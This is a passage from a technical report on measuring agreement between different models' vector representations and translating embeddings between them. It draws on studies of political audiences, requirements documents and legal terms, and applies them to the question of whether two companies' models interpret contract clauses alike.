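Here $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the ranks of the pair $(i,j)$ in models A and B, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are their weighted averages. In the simplest version, $W_{ij}$ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ is large enough to include every sentence, the result is ordinary RSA. The table gives approximate averages for sentences from the web.

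| Neighbours counted per sentence | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 (0.5% of the sentences) | 0.10 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.31 |
| All | 0.53 |

The measure doesn't always rise with the size of the neighbourhood. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five groups. When they moved the groups around but kept the arrangement within each group, agreement was 1.00 among close neighbours and 0.14 overall. When they kept the groups in place and shuffled the points within them, agreement was −0.16 among the closest neighbours and 0.93 overall.

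However, a score of 0.10 is well above chance, because the chance level for small neighbourhoods is well below zero. If two models, A and B, are unrelated and ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, about half of the selected pairs are close in A, so their rank is near 0 in A and could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in B. The other half have ranks near 0 in B and anywhere from 0 to 1 in A. The average rank is then 1/4 in each model, the covariance is −1/16 and the variance is 5/48, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The way the measure selects pairs therefore probably explains part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.53.

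Wu and Khosla also tested agreement among sentences written to be similar. For each of five properties, they used one language model to write 50 variants of each of 150 sentences, keeping that property fixed, and a second model to check the variants. They then measured ordinary RSA within each group of 50. For comparison, agreement across the original sentences was 0.48.

| What the 50 variants share | Agreement |
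|---|---|
| The task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| The meaning, in different words | 0.50 |
| The surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| The relations described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| The grammatical form, with different content words | 0.33 |

The models agreed about as well within most groups as across unrelated sentences, so they do badly on only some fine distinctions. They agreed least on sentences with the same grammatical form, which is a concern for contracts because drafters often reuse one template for many obligations.

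### Negation and swapped roles

Two models might agree on a sentence only because they both respond to its words. To find out which aspects of meaning matter, Wu and Khosla changed one aspect of the sentences given to model B. If $g(x_j)$ is the changed version of sentence $x_j$, their counterfactual test correlates the distances

$$D^A_{ij} = d\bigl(f_A(x_i), f_A(x_j)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\bigl(f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j))\bigr)$$

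over all $i \neq j$. They then compared this correlation with ordinary RSA. A large drop means that the change moves the sentence a long way in B. A small drop means that the changed sentence stays near its original position, relative to the distances between different sentences.

They tested four kinds of change, with 750 pairs of sentences for each:

- Changes to logical scope, in principle, alter what words such as "all", "not" or "only" govern. One pair changes "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle".
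- Changes to event roles swap who does what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president".
- Changes to hierarchical syntax alter the roles inside an embedded clause.
- Changes to discourse structure reverse the order of sentences.

Changes to logical scope lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18, while the other three kinds of change hardly affected it. Wu and Khosla conclude that agreement on the sentences in those three tests depends largely on shared words.

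An invented example shows why negation lowers agreement and swapping the parties does not. The original clause is "The supplier shall compensate the customer for delays." Suppose both models place clauses in a space with three coordinates. The first is the topic (0 for delays, 1 for strikes, 2 for defects). The second is 3 if the clause imposes a duty and 0 if it excludes one. The third is 0 if the supplier pays and 0.3 if the customer pays. The table gives distances in model B to two other clauses, "The supplier shall not compensate the customer for strikes" and "The supplier shall compensate the customer for defects."

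| Clause given to model B | Distance to the strikes clause | Distance to the defects clause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| "The customer shall compensate the supplier for delays" | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| "The supplier shall not compensate the customer for delays" | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Model A receives the original clause and places it closer to the defects clause. Swapping the parties in model B's version barely changes the distances, so agreement stays high even though the other company now has to pay. Negating the clause instead reverses the order of the distances, and agreement falls. A large drop is better for the two companies because it means that comparing vectors could reveal a missing "not". The small drop for event roles suggests that the comparison could easily miss swapped parties.

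The result for logical scope may be less general than its name suggests. The sentences come from contradictory pairs in SICK, a public collection, and replacing "nobody" with "a person" tests whether a sentence is negated more than it tests which part the negation applies to. This replacement also changes the wording, whereas swapping the president and the doctor keeps every word. Wu and Khosla note that the effect of scope grows through the middle layers of the networks, which suggests that it doesn't come only from different words. But they acknowledge that changing a sentence in this way may alter several properties at once. A harder test for contracts would compare "The supplier is liable only for direct losses" with "Only the supplier is liable for direct losses", which use the same words.

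### Paraphrases, scrambled sentences and invented words

A useful comparison of contracts should also ignore rewording that preserves the meaning. Wu and Khosla gave one model 750 original sentences and the other model a paraphrase of each. Agreement fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. When the second model received the same words in random order, agreement fell to 0.22. Scrambling that destroys the sentence therefore lowers agreement a good deal, even though swapping two nouns in a grammatical sentence has little effect.

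The researchers repeated the tests with two kinds of map between the models: orthogonal Procrustes maps and linear maps that could also stretch the space. They fitted each map on intact sentences and applied it, without refitting, to the changed ones. With both kinds, changes to logical scope again did the most damage, and paraphrases did less damage than scrambling. So a map fitted on ordinary clauses should send a clause and its paraphrase to similar places.

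Some of the agreement between models does not depend on meaning. When Wu and Khosla replaced all the content words with invented ones but kept the grammar, agreement was 0.34, and it was still 0.31 for shuffled lists of invented words. Replacing a single noun with an invented word left agreement at about 0.48. Two models could therefore show agreement on clauses containing "estoppel" even if neither had learned what the word means.

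### Trends with model size after correction

Gröger and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about broad and fine agreement. They tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis's prediction that more capable language models agree more with vision models, and found that the trend remains after correction only for nearest neighbours.

The correction accounts for two ways in which larger models get higher scores by chance. The first is width, the number of coordinates in a vector. Wider vectors allow more coincidental correlations, which raise many measures of overall similarity. Width does not affect the chance overlap between two sets of $k$ neighbours, which is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items. The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models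 have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions hundreds of times, using the same shuffle in every layer, and recorded the best match each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of these results exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

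They then correlated the scores with each language model's capability. The table shows this correlation before and after correction. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in another.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
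| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trend becomes much weaker but persists on at least some measures. Agreement remains above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, on both local and global measures.

### Why both findings can hold

Wu and Khosla compare broad and fine agreement within the same pairs of models, while Gröger and colleagues track how each kind of agreement changes as models become more capable. Both findings are true in the following invented example.

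| Models | Agreement among neighbours | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|
| Two less capable models | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Two more capable models | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In each row, overall agreement is stronger than agreement among neighbours, as Wu and Khosla found. Only agreement among neighbours increases from the first row to the second, as Gröger and colleagues found. Wu and Khosla make the same point about their results.

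The two biases that Gröger and colleagues identified are also unlikely to explain the score of 0.53. In their simulations, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at any width, unlike those of the other global measures. Wu and Khosla used one fixed layer per model, so they did not select the best of many matches.

Both teams looked at neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues counted how many two models share, while Wu and Khosla compared the order of the distances. Models agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart they are, so a measure that depends on distances should give a lower score.

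### Links between items and the distances along them

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You and colleagues argue that whether a measure uses neighbours or distances matters more than whether it is local or global. Earlier comparisons used neighbour overlap as the local measure and distance-based measures as the global ones, so they changed both properties at once.

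The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 items with the shortest loop-free network of links, called a minimum spanning tree. They then counted how many of the 1,023 links each pair of models shared. After the same correction for chance, this overlap generally increased with model capability, as neighbour overlap did.

They next gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

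$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right).$$

$\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the distances in the two models after putting them on a common scale, and $\tau$ now sets how sharply a link loses weight when the two distances differ. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the link keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost none at $\tau = 0.01$. The table shows the average share of the original agreement that remained.

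| Tolerance $\tau$ | Nearest neighbours (%) | Spanning tree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A stricter measure always gives lower scores, so some loss is unavoidable. Scores also rose less steeply with model capability as the tolerance shrank, both for neighbours and for the spanning tree, which is more informative than the loss itself.

The spanning tree partly reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and each link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two items, so at least 512 of its 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. This may be why its scores correlated closely with neighbour overlap (0.968). The study therefore gives good evidence that distances converge less than neighbours do, but weaker evidence that models converge on a shared global structure.

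### Layers, newer models and model families

Gröger's and You's teams both compared language models with vision models. Such pairs agree much less than two language models do. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, neighbour overlap between the language model Qwen3-8B and the text encoder NV-Embed-v2 was about 0.5 for many pairs of layers, while the best score between Qwen3-8B and a vision model on the same dataset was 0.143.

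The final layers never gave the highest agreement in this study, and sometimes gave far less than the best layers. Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer, so their results may understate the agreement possible between their models. Companies that compare contracts using their models' internal vectors would also need to choose the layers carefully.

Agreement between language and vision models also depended on the quality of the text. Koepke and colleagues had found that agreement did not rise with capability among newer language models on Wikipedia captions. With these short, noisy captions, the later study found a correlation of 0.46 across 21 language models between agreement and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and shortening those captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. Agreement did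 not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, so a more capable model does not necessarily agree better with others.

There is less evidence on how size affects agreement between two language models. Wu and Khosla averaged over all pairs, so their results can't show whether larger models agree better on fine distinctions or whether encoders differ from next-word models. Half of their models are older encoders, and two current language models might agree better than the average. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how models arrange emotions and finds that including models with 7 billion or more parameters did not change agreement. Model family seemed to matter more than size. Despite different training data, two Llama models of different sizes were about as alike as one model at two scales, but this is only one pair.

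### From agreement to translation

Agreement scores don't determine how well a translation will work. Vec2vec, for example, sometimes matched vectors accurately despite a low average cosine and sometimes failed on medical records that matched almost perfectly without translation.

Wu and Khosla did not settle this even for the maps they fitted, because they scored each map by how well its output correlated with the target vectors, not by whether the nearest vector was the right one. The companies could test this on their own contract by translating each clause and adding negated and party-swapped versions to the candidates. The counterfactual results suggest that the swapped versions would be harder to tell from the original than the negated ones.

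## Value-laden and specialised terms: political audiences, requirements documents and contracts

Contract disputes often depend on the meaning of a few words. Some, such as "fair" and "reasonable", are common words that people apply according to their values, while others, such as "estoppel", are technical terms that most people never use. If the translated vector for one of these words misses its target, the map may have failed, or the writers of the two training texts may have used the word differently. Researchers have used such misses to look for differences in usage between political audiences and between technical fields, but it is often hard to tell which cause is responsible.

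### Comments on CNN and Fox News as separate languages

*We Don't Speak the Same Language* (KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) treats the comments of different news audiences as separate languages and translates single words between them. Its dataset contains 86.6 million comments by 6.5 million users on the YouTube videos of four US networks: CNN, MSNBC, Fox News and One America News Network (OANN). The main analysis uses only the 51 million top-level comments, because replies often argue against the comment above them.

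For each network, the researchers trained 100-dimensional fastText vectors on the same amount of text. Their seed pairs were very common words such as "the" and "of", which they expected every audience to use the same way. They fitted an orthogonal map to these pairs and translated the 5,000 most frequent other words, choosing each translation from 10,000 candidates. The table shows the percentage of words that mapped to themselves in the 2020 comments.

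| Direction | Larger samples | Samples cut to the size of OANN's |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to MSNBC | 94.2 | 62.0 |
| CNN to Fox News | 90.2 | 61.1 |
| Fox News to MSNBC | 88.7 | 53.2 |
| Fox News to OANN | – | 52.7 |
| CNN to OANN | – | 42.2 |

With the larger samples, about 490 of the 5,000 words failed to map to themselves between CNN and Fox News, compared with 290 between CNN and MSNBC. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that the scores fit a political spectrum running from MSNBC through CNN and Fox News to OANN.

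Much of the mismatch is unrelated to politics, however. Cutting the other networks' samples to the size of OANN's, which had the fewest comments, lowered the CNN–Fox News score by 29 percentage points, or about 1,450 more mismatched words. The likely cause is noise from having less text, though the list of test words also changed slightly. The difference between CNN's scores with Fox News and with MSNBC shrank from 4 points to less than 1. Translating between two random halves of one network's comments would show how many words are mismatched through noise alone, but the researchers do not report such a test.

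Which networks match most closely also depends on whose comments are included. When the researchers assigned each user to the network where that user commented most, CNN matched Fox News (84.3%) better than it matched MSNBC (82.0%). They suggest that this filter splits liberal users between the two liberal networks.

### Wrong translation or different usage

The mismatched pairs have several different explanations, as these examples show.

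| CNN word | Fox News word | Do both refer to the same thing? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| allegations | accusations | Nearly | Near-synonyms |
| mueller | muller | Yes | Misspelling |
| pelosi | pelousy | Yes | Insulting nickname |
| protests | riots | Often | Different judgements of the same events |
| solar | fossil | No | Opposite views on energy |
| democrats | republicans | No | Opposite views of the two parties |

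In a random sample of 100 mismatched pairs, 23 were near-synonyms and three were spelling errors, so about a quarter were harmless. The nickname is also correct in one sense, because it refers to the right person, but it adds an insult.

"Democrats" is a more serious case because both audiences agree on which party the word names, so translating it as "republicans" is wrong. But the map may have worked as intended, because a word's vector depends on the words around it, and CNN viewers praise the Democrats in much the same words that Fox News viewers use to praise the Republicans.

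A perfect map can produce this error. Suppose, for example, that each vector has three coordinates. The first is 2 for any word about politics, the second is 0.5 for Democrats or −0.5 for Republicans, and the third is 1 for praise or −1 for blame.

| Word | CNN model | Fox News model |
|---|---|---|
| democrats | (2, 0.5, 1) | (2, 0.5, −1) |
| republicans | (2, −0.5, −1) | (2, −0.5, 1) |

The two models already share coordinates, so no rotation is needed. CNN's "democrats" has a cosine of 0.62 with Fox News's "democrats" but 0.90 with Fox News's "republicans", so the search returns "republicans". Translation between two companies' models could confuse "supplier" and "customer" in the same way if each company's emails praised its own conduct and complained about the other side's.

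Noise could push a vector to the same wrong place. Let $a_w$ and $b_w$ be the vectors that models A and B would learn for a word $w$ from unlimited text of their own kind, and let $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ be the noise in the vectors they actually learned. If $W$ is the fitted rotation and $W_0$ is the best possible one, the translated vector misses its target by

$$W(a_w+\eta_A)-(b_w+\eta_B)=\underbrace{(W-W_0)\,a_w}_{\text{error in the map}}+\underbrace{(W_0a_w-b_w)}_{\text{difference in use}}+\underbrace{(W\eta_A-\eta_B)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

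The two vectors show only the total, so researchers need more evidence to separate the parts. Retraining both models on new samples of text changes the noise, and fitting the map with other seed pairs changes the map's error. A miss that persists through both checks probably reflects a difference in use. Someone still has to read the sentences to find out whether the groups mean different things by the word or only hold different opinions about the same thing.

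*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) reports that using a fitted map to find differences in word usage gives unstable results, even when the embeddings were trained on the same texts. The paper recommends comparing a word's nearest neighbours in each space instead, which needs no map.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also compared neighbours, and found that a word can map to itself even when its neighbours in the two models are quite different. They divided the number of neighbours that a word and its translation shared by the number of distinct words in the two lists of ten. The average was 37.9% between CNN and Fox News, or roughly five or six shared neighbours out of ten, and 41.5% between CNN and MSNBC, or about six. Most of this disagreement therefore also appears between two audiences with similar politics. A contract word that passes the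 top-1 test may likewise have different associations in the two models.

The method has also worked outside the United States. *Exploring Polarization of Users Behavior on Twitter* (2021) applied it to opposing groups of Twitter users during the 2019 protests in South America. The differences it found were mainly ideological, political or related to the protests.

### Words that mean different things to different engineers

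Before building software, developers meet the future users and other experts to agree on what it should do, and record the result in a requirements document. A misunderstood word at this stage can lead to expensive mistakes later. In *An NLP Approach for Cross-domain Ambiguity Detection in Requirements Engineering* (2019), Ferrari and Esuli tried to predict which words would cause misunderstandings when people from different fields meet.

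They downloaded up to 10,000 Wikipedia pages for each of five fields (computer science, electronic engineering, mechanical engineering, medicine and sport) and trained a word2vec model on each set. For every noun that was frequent in at least two fields, they compared its 100 nearest neighbours in each model. "Argument", for example, is close to "proposition" and "predicate" in computer science, and to "opinion" and "critic" in medicine. The ambiguity score of a term $t$ is

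$$V(t)=\sum_{w}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(s_1(t,w),\dots,s_n(t,w)\bigr)}{R(t,w)},$$

where $s_i(t,w)$ is the similarity between $t$ and its neighbour $w$ in field $i$, or 0 if $w$ is not on that field's list. $R(t,w)$ is the best rank that $w$ reaches on any list, so close neighbours count for more.

Ferrari and Esuli invented seven software projects that would bring some of these fields together. For each project, they took the ten highest-scoring terms and ten others at random. Two people then read a sentence from each field containing the term and rated how far its meaning differed on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers first did the rating themselves, then repeated it with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

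To measure how well people agreed with the method, they paired each high-scoring term with each of the ten others and calculated the share of pairs, ignoring ties, in which people also found the high-scoring term more ambiguous. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Project | Number of fields | Agreement with the researchers | Agreement with the hired workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light controller | 2 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
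| Mechanical design software | 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Medical software | 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Athletes' network | 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Medical device | 3 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Medical robot | 4 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sports rehabilitation machine | 5 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.49 |

With only ten terms in each group, a random ranking would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 on 95% of projects. Two of the 14 results are above that range, and one is below it. The method did somewhat better than chance by the researchers' own ratings, but no better by the workers' ratings.

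The ratings were also unreliable. The two researchers gave a term the same rating 54% of the time and the workers only 29%, while people choosing among the four options at random would agree 25% of the time. When Ferrari and Esuli also counted ratings one point apart as agreement, the figures rose to 91% and 80%, but random choices would then agree 62.5% of the time. None of the raters was an expert in the fields. Several saw no difference between "ion" in electronics and in medicine, although Ferrari and Esuli think experts might.

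Some of the method's errors are relevant to contracts. It ranked "consequence" as highly ambiguous because the word's 200 nearest neighbours in computer science, electronic engineering and medicine had only nine words in common, although the sample sentences all used it to mean the effect of something. An abstract word can evidently keep its meaning while the subjects around it change completely. The method also underestimated the ambiguity of "law". Computer science and electronic engineering both use the word for laws of nature and for law enforcement, so its neighbours were similar across the two fields even though it had several meanings in each.

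Ferrari and Esuli advise against using their method on rare terms, which would rule out "estoppel" in most collections of text.

### Aligned vectors for the same engineering fields

Jain, Malhotra and colleagues (2019) used the same seven projects in *Cross-Domain Ambiguity Detection using Linear Transformation of Word Embedding Spaces*, but compared aligned vectors instead of neighbours. They trained word2vec on 16,420 to 20,000 Wikipedia articles per field. To align more than two fields at once, they rotated every space towards a common target with the Procrustes formula, replaced the target with the average of the rotated spaces, and repeated both steps until the fit stopped improving.

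If $v_i$ is a word's aligned vector in field $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of times the word occurs there, its ambiguity score is the weighted average distance

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(c_i+c_j)\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)}{\sum_{i<j}(c_i+c_j)}.$$

A score of 0 means the vectors coincide in every field, and 1 means they are unrelated on average. The table gives some scores for pairs of fields.

| Word | Compared with computer science | Score |
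|---|---|---|
| compression | Medicine | 1.10 |
| thread | Mechanical engineering | 1.08 |
| state | Sport | 1.01 |
| deal | Electronic engineering | 0.70 |
| government | Medicine | 0.16 |
| required | Mechanical engineering | 0.13 |
| authority | Electronic engineering | 0.11 |

Several of the high-scoring words have a familiar technical meaning in at least one of the fields. A thread, for example, is a sequence of instructions in computing and the ridge on a screw in mechanical engineering. But the abstract word "authority" was among the ten most stable words in five of the seven projects, and "required" in four. Both are also common in contracts. Abstract words therefore don't always translate badly, at least when they are frequent. Jain and colleagues tested only words that occurred at least 1,000 times in one field and at least half as often in another. None of these fields deals specifically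 with authority, so comparing company law with military manuals might give a different result.

The two methods disagree most about names. For the light controller, neighbour comparison ranked "michael" the fourth most ambiguous of 986 words, while the aligned vectors ranked it 933rd. Each field mentions different Michaels alongside different people, which changes the word's neighbours but not its general position among names. Jain and colleagues argue that a map is better here because it uses the whole vocabulary. They also cite a German test based on human ratings of how much words change meaning in specialised text, in which linear maps did much better than other ways of aligning the spaces. But they did not compare their own scores with human judgements. For a disputed contract word, it would be sensible to check both its aligned vector and its neighbours, since each method can wrongly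 flag words that the other does not.

### Ten contract terms

The table describes ten terms that might appear in a supply contract. Its frequency and concreteness entries are rough judgements, not published counts or ratings.

| Term | General English | Concreteness | Main risk in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | Common | Abstract | Groups apply it differently; it can also mean a market or pale |
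| reasonable | Common | Abstract | The models may agree on the word but not on which conduct qualifies |
| harm | Common | Partly concrete | Texts differ in whether it covers financial or emotional damage |
| consent | Fairly common | Abstract | Medicine, data protection and contract law set different conditions |
| estoppel | Very rare | Abstract | Noise, if a model has learned from little legal text |
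| indemnify | Rare | Abstract | Confusion with "compensate" or "reimburse" |
| force majeure | Rare | Abstract | A model may have no vector for the phrase as a whole |
| invoice | Fairly common | Mostly concrete | Low |
| warehouse | Common | Concrete | Low, except in texts about data storage |
| thirty | Common | Abstract | Low |

Published lists would be less helpful for the legal terms than for the others. The Brysbaert concreteness ratings include only words that at least 85% of the raters knew, so they may well omit "estoppel". Word counts from general English are also a poor guide to how often a term appears in a model's training data, because "indemnify" may be rare in news reports but appear in a large share of commercial contracts.

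More legal text should help with terms like "estoppel", which legal writers use fairly consistently, as papers on language technology do with "recall" and "precision". Training text of trillions of words may already contain enough examples. The terms can still differ between legal systems. In English law, promissory estoppel generally works only as a defence, while American courts can also treat it as grounds for a claim. A map between a model trained on English cases and one trained on American cases might therefore misplace the term slightly.

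More text would not remove a difference in how people use "fair" and "reasonable", but it is less clear that such words translate badly. The mismatches that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues highlight are mostly names of people, parties and political movements, not general value words. "Fair" could well map to itself between CNN and Fox News, because both audiences use it to approve of how someone treats people, even if they disagree about who deserves approval.

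Research on moral judgement in language models shows why a correct translation might not be enough. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' choices in moral dilemmas with the values of human respondents who spoke the same language. The choices were negatively associated with concern for fairness in English and positively associated with it in Spanish. The human data came from native speakers, so errors in translating the data can't explain the difference. In another analysis in the paper, however, fairness made models more likely to call an action permissible in English, Russian and Chinese.

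*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separated the language of the dilemma from the language of the model's reasoning, and found that the verdict followed the language of reasoning. A model could oppose someone's position in one language and support it when given a standard translation of the same story. Both papers compare languages within a model, so they don't show how far two English models would differ over "fair". They do show that a model can translate a value word accurately and still apply it inconsistently.

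### Tests on legal terms

No published study seems to have tested whether terms of art from contracts or treaties translate correctly between the vectors of two separately trained models. The closest is the English–Chinese experiment by Ding and colleagues, which tested words common in legal documents without singling out terms of art like "estoppel". Its accuracy on law was low, possibly in part because its English legal text had only about 21 million words, compared with 530 million for medicine and 222 million for finance.

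Other work tests legal vectors within a single model. *An Evaluation Dataset for Legal Word Embedding* (2022) contains 1,134 analogy questions on Chinese legal terms. *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022) used 1,000 legal terms to assess fastText, GloVe and Law2Vec (word vectors for legal text) separately. Researchers could use the same terms to test translation by fitting a map between two English models on ordinary words, then checking how many of the legal terms map to themselves.

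Tests between legal systems would need more careful answer keys. *Building from Scratch* (2025), a project to match Chinese and Japanese legal terms, gives the example of 裁判. In Japanese law it refers strictly to a court's trial or judgment, but in Chinese it can also mean a decision more generally, or a referee. Using identically written words as seed pairs would wrongly treat the two as equivalent. The words for "contract" (合同 in Chinese and 契約 in Japanese) have the opposite problem. They look different but have the same core meaning in civil law, though the legal doctrines can differ on peripheral points.

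Laws can be compared without translating vectors if one model embeds all the texts. *Bridging National and International Legal Data* (2026) describes a system that embeds articles of law from several countries with one multilingual encoder and then searches for similar provisions. Two companies could also agree on a shared encoder to compare clauses. They would not need a map between their own models' vectors, but the comparison would show how the shared encoder represents the clauses, not how each company's model does.

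Current language models are tested on their answers instead of their vectors. *CrossLex* (2026) covers 55 legal issues in jurisdictions including China and California, and matches rules that address the same problem even if their wording and legal consequences differ. The wrong answer options include rules from another jurisdiction. This approach would suit contract terms well because it tests what a rule does in a given situation, not whether two words look alike.

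A model's answers may not reliably show what it has learned about a term, though. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions based on real cases to leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with settings chosen to minimise randomness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can show how ordinary people understand the wording of a law. Their answers correlated at best moderately with people's, which the paper considers too weak for use in court. Both findings predate the strongest current models, but companies that compare two models' answers should still ask each question several times.

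### Definitions and seed pairs as a remedy

Parties to a contract can define their terms and supply them as seed pairs, rather than rely on the meanings a model has learned. These measures solve different problems, and neither guarantees that the terms will have the same meaning in both models.

A seed pair for "estoppel" has little effect on the fitted rotation when there are many other pairs. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "estoppel" needed a rotation of 55 degrees while the other words needed 90. If "estoppel" were one of 5,000 seed pairs and all the others needed 90 degrees, it would change the fitted rotation by less than a hundredth of a degree, and "estoppel" would still land next to "waiver".

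The parties could bypass the map for this word and list "estoppel" in one model as the translation of "estoppel" in the other. This would stop the search from returning "waiver", but it would assume that the term means the same thing in both models, which is what the companies wanted to find out. So disputed terms are more useful for testing the map than for fitting it. For a similar reason, the political study used only common function words as seeds.

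A definition adds information that a seed pair lacks. If the contract defines estoppel as "the rule that stops a party from going back on a position on which the other party has reasonably relied", the definition replaces a rare word with several common ones, which should reduce the noise.

However, the model has to receive the definition when it computes the vector. A static word vector stays the same however the contract defines the word. A text encoder that receives only clause 14 can't use a definition in clause 1 either. The companies would have to insert the definition into each clause that uses the term, or embed the clause and the definition together.

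The definition also introduces "reasonably", and the models may differ on that word instead. Averaging can hide the difference. Suppose a definition has six important words with unrelated vectors of equal length, and its own vector is their average. If five of the words match perfectly after translation and "reasonably" has a cosine of only 0.6 with its counterpart, the cosine between the two versions of the definition is

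$$\frac{5+0.6}{6}\approx 0.93.$$

The definitions would look almost identical, even though a dispute might depend entirely on whether someone's reliance was reasonable. Real encoders do more than average the word vectors, but a small change in one word can still have little effect on the vector for a whole sentence, as the tests with swapped roles showed.

The parties could define "reasonably" as "in the way a prudent buyer would act", but then they would need to agree on "prudent". Every chain of definitions ends in words that the contract leaves undefined. Ferrari and Esuli describe a related remedy from software engineering, where requirements are written in fixed sentence templates. Templates make sentence structure clearer, but they can't ensure that readers from different fields understand the words in the same way.

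It helps to end the chain in words that translate well and that both sides can check against facts. For example, "reasonable notice" could become "written notice at least thirty days before delivery". Number words such as "thirty" aligned well even across languages, and both sides can use a calendar to check whether the notice was in time, without comparing vectors.

For terms that can't be reduced to numbers, the contract could include worked cases, such as delays that count as force majeure and delays that don't. The companies could then ask both models to classify new cases and compare their answers. This would detect differences in how the models apply the term even if its vectors matched perfectly, but only for the kinds of case the companies thought to include.

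Precise terms are also less flexible. Drafters often choose "reasonable" because they can't foresee every situation and want a judge or arbitrator to have some discretion. A thirty-day rule is easy to translate, but it would still apply if a flood closed the only road to the warehouse on the twenty-ninth day.
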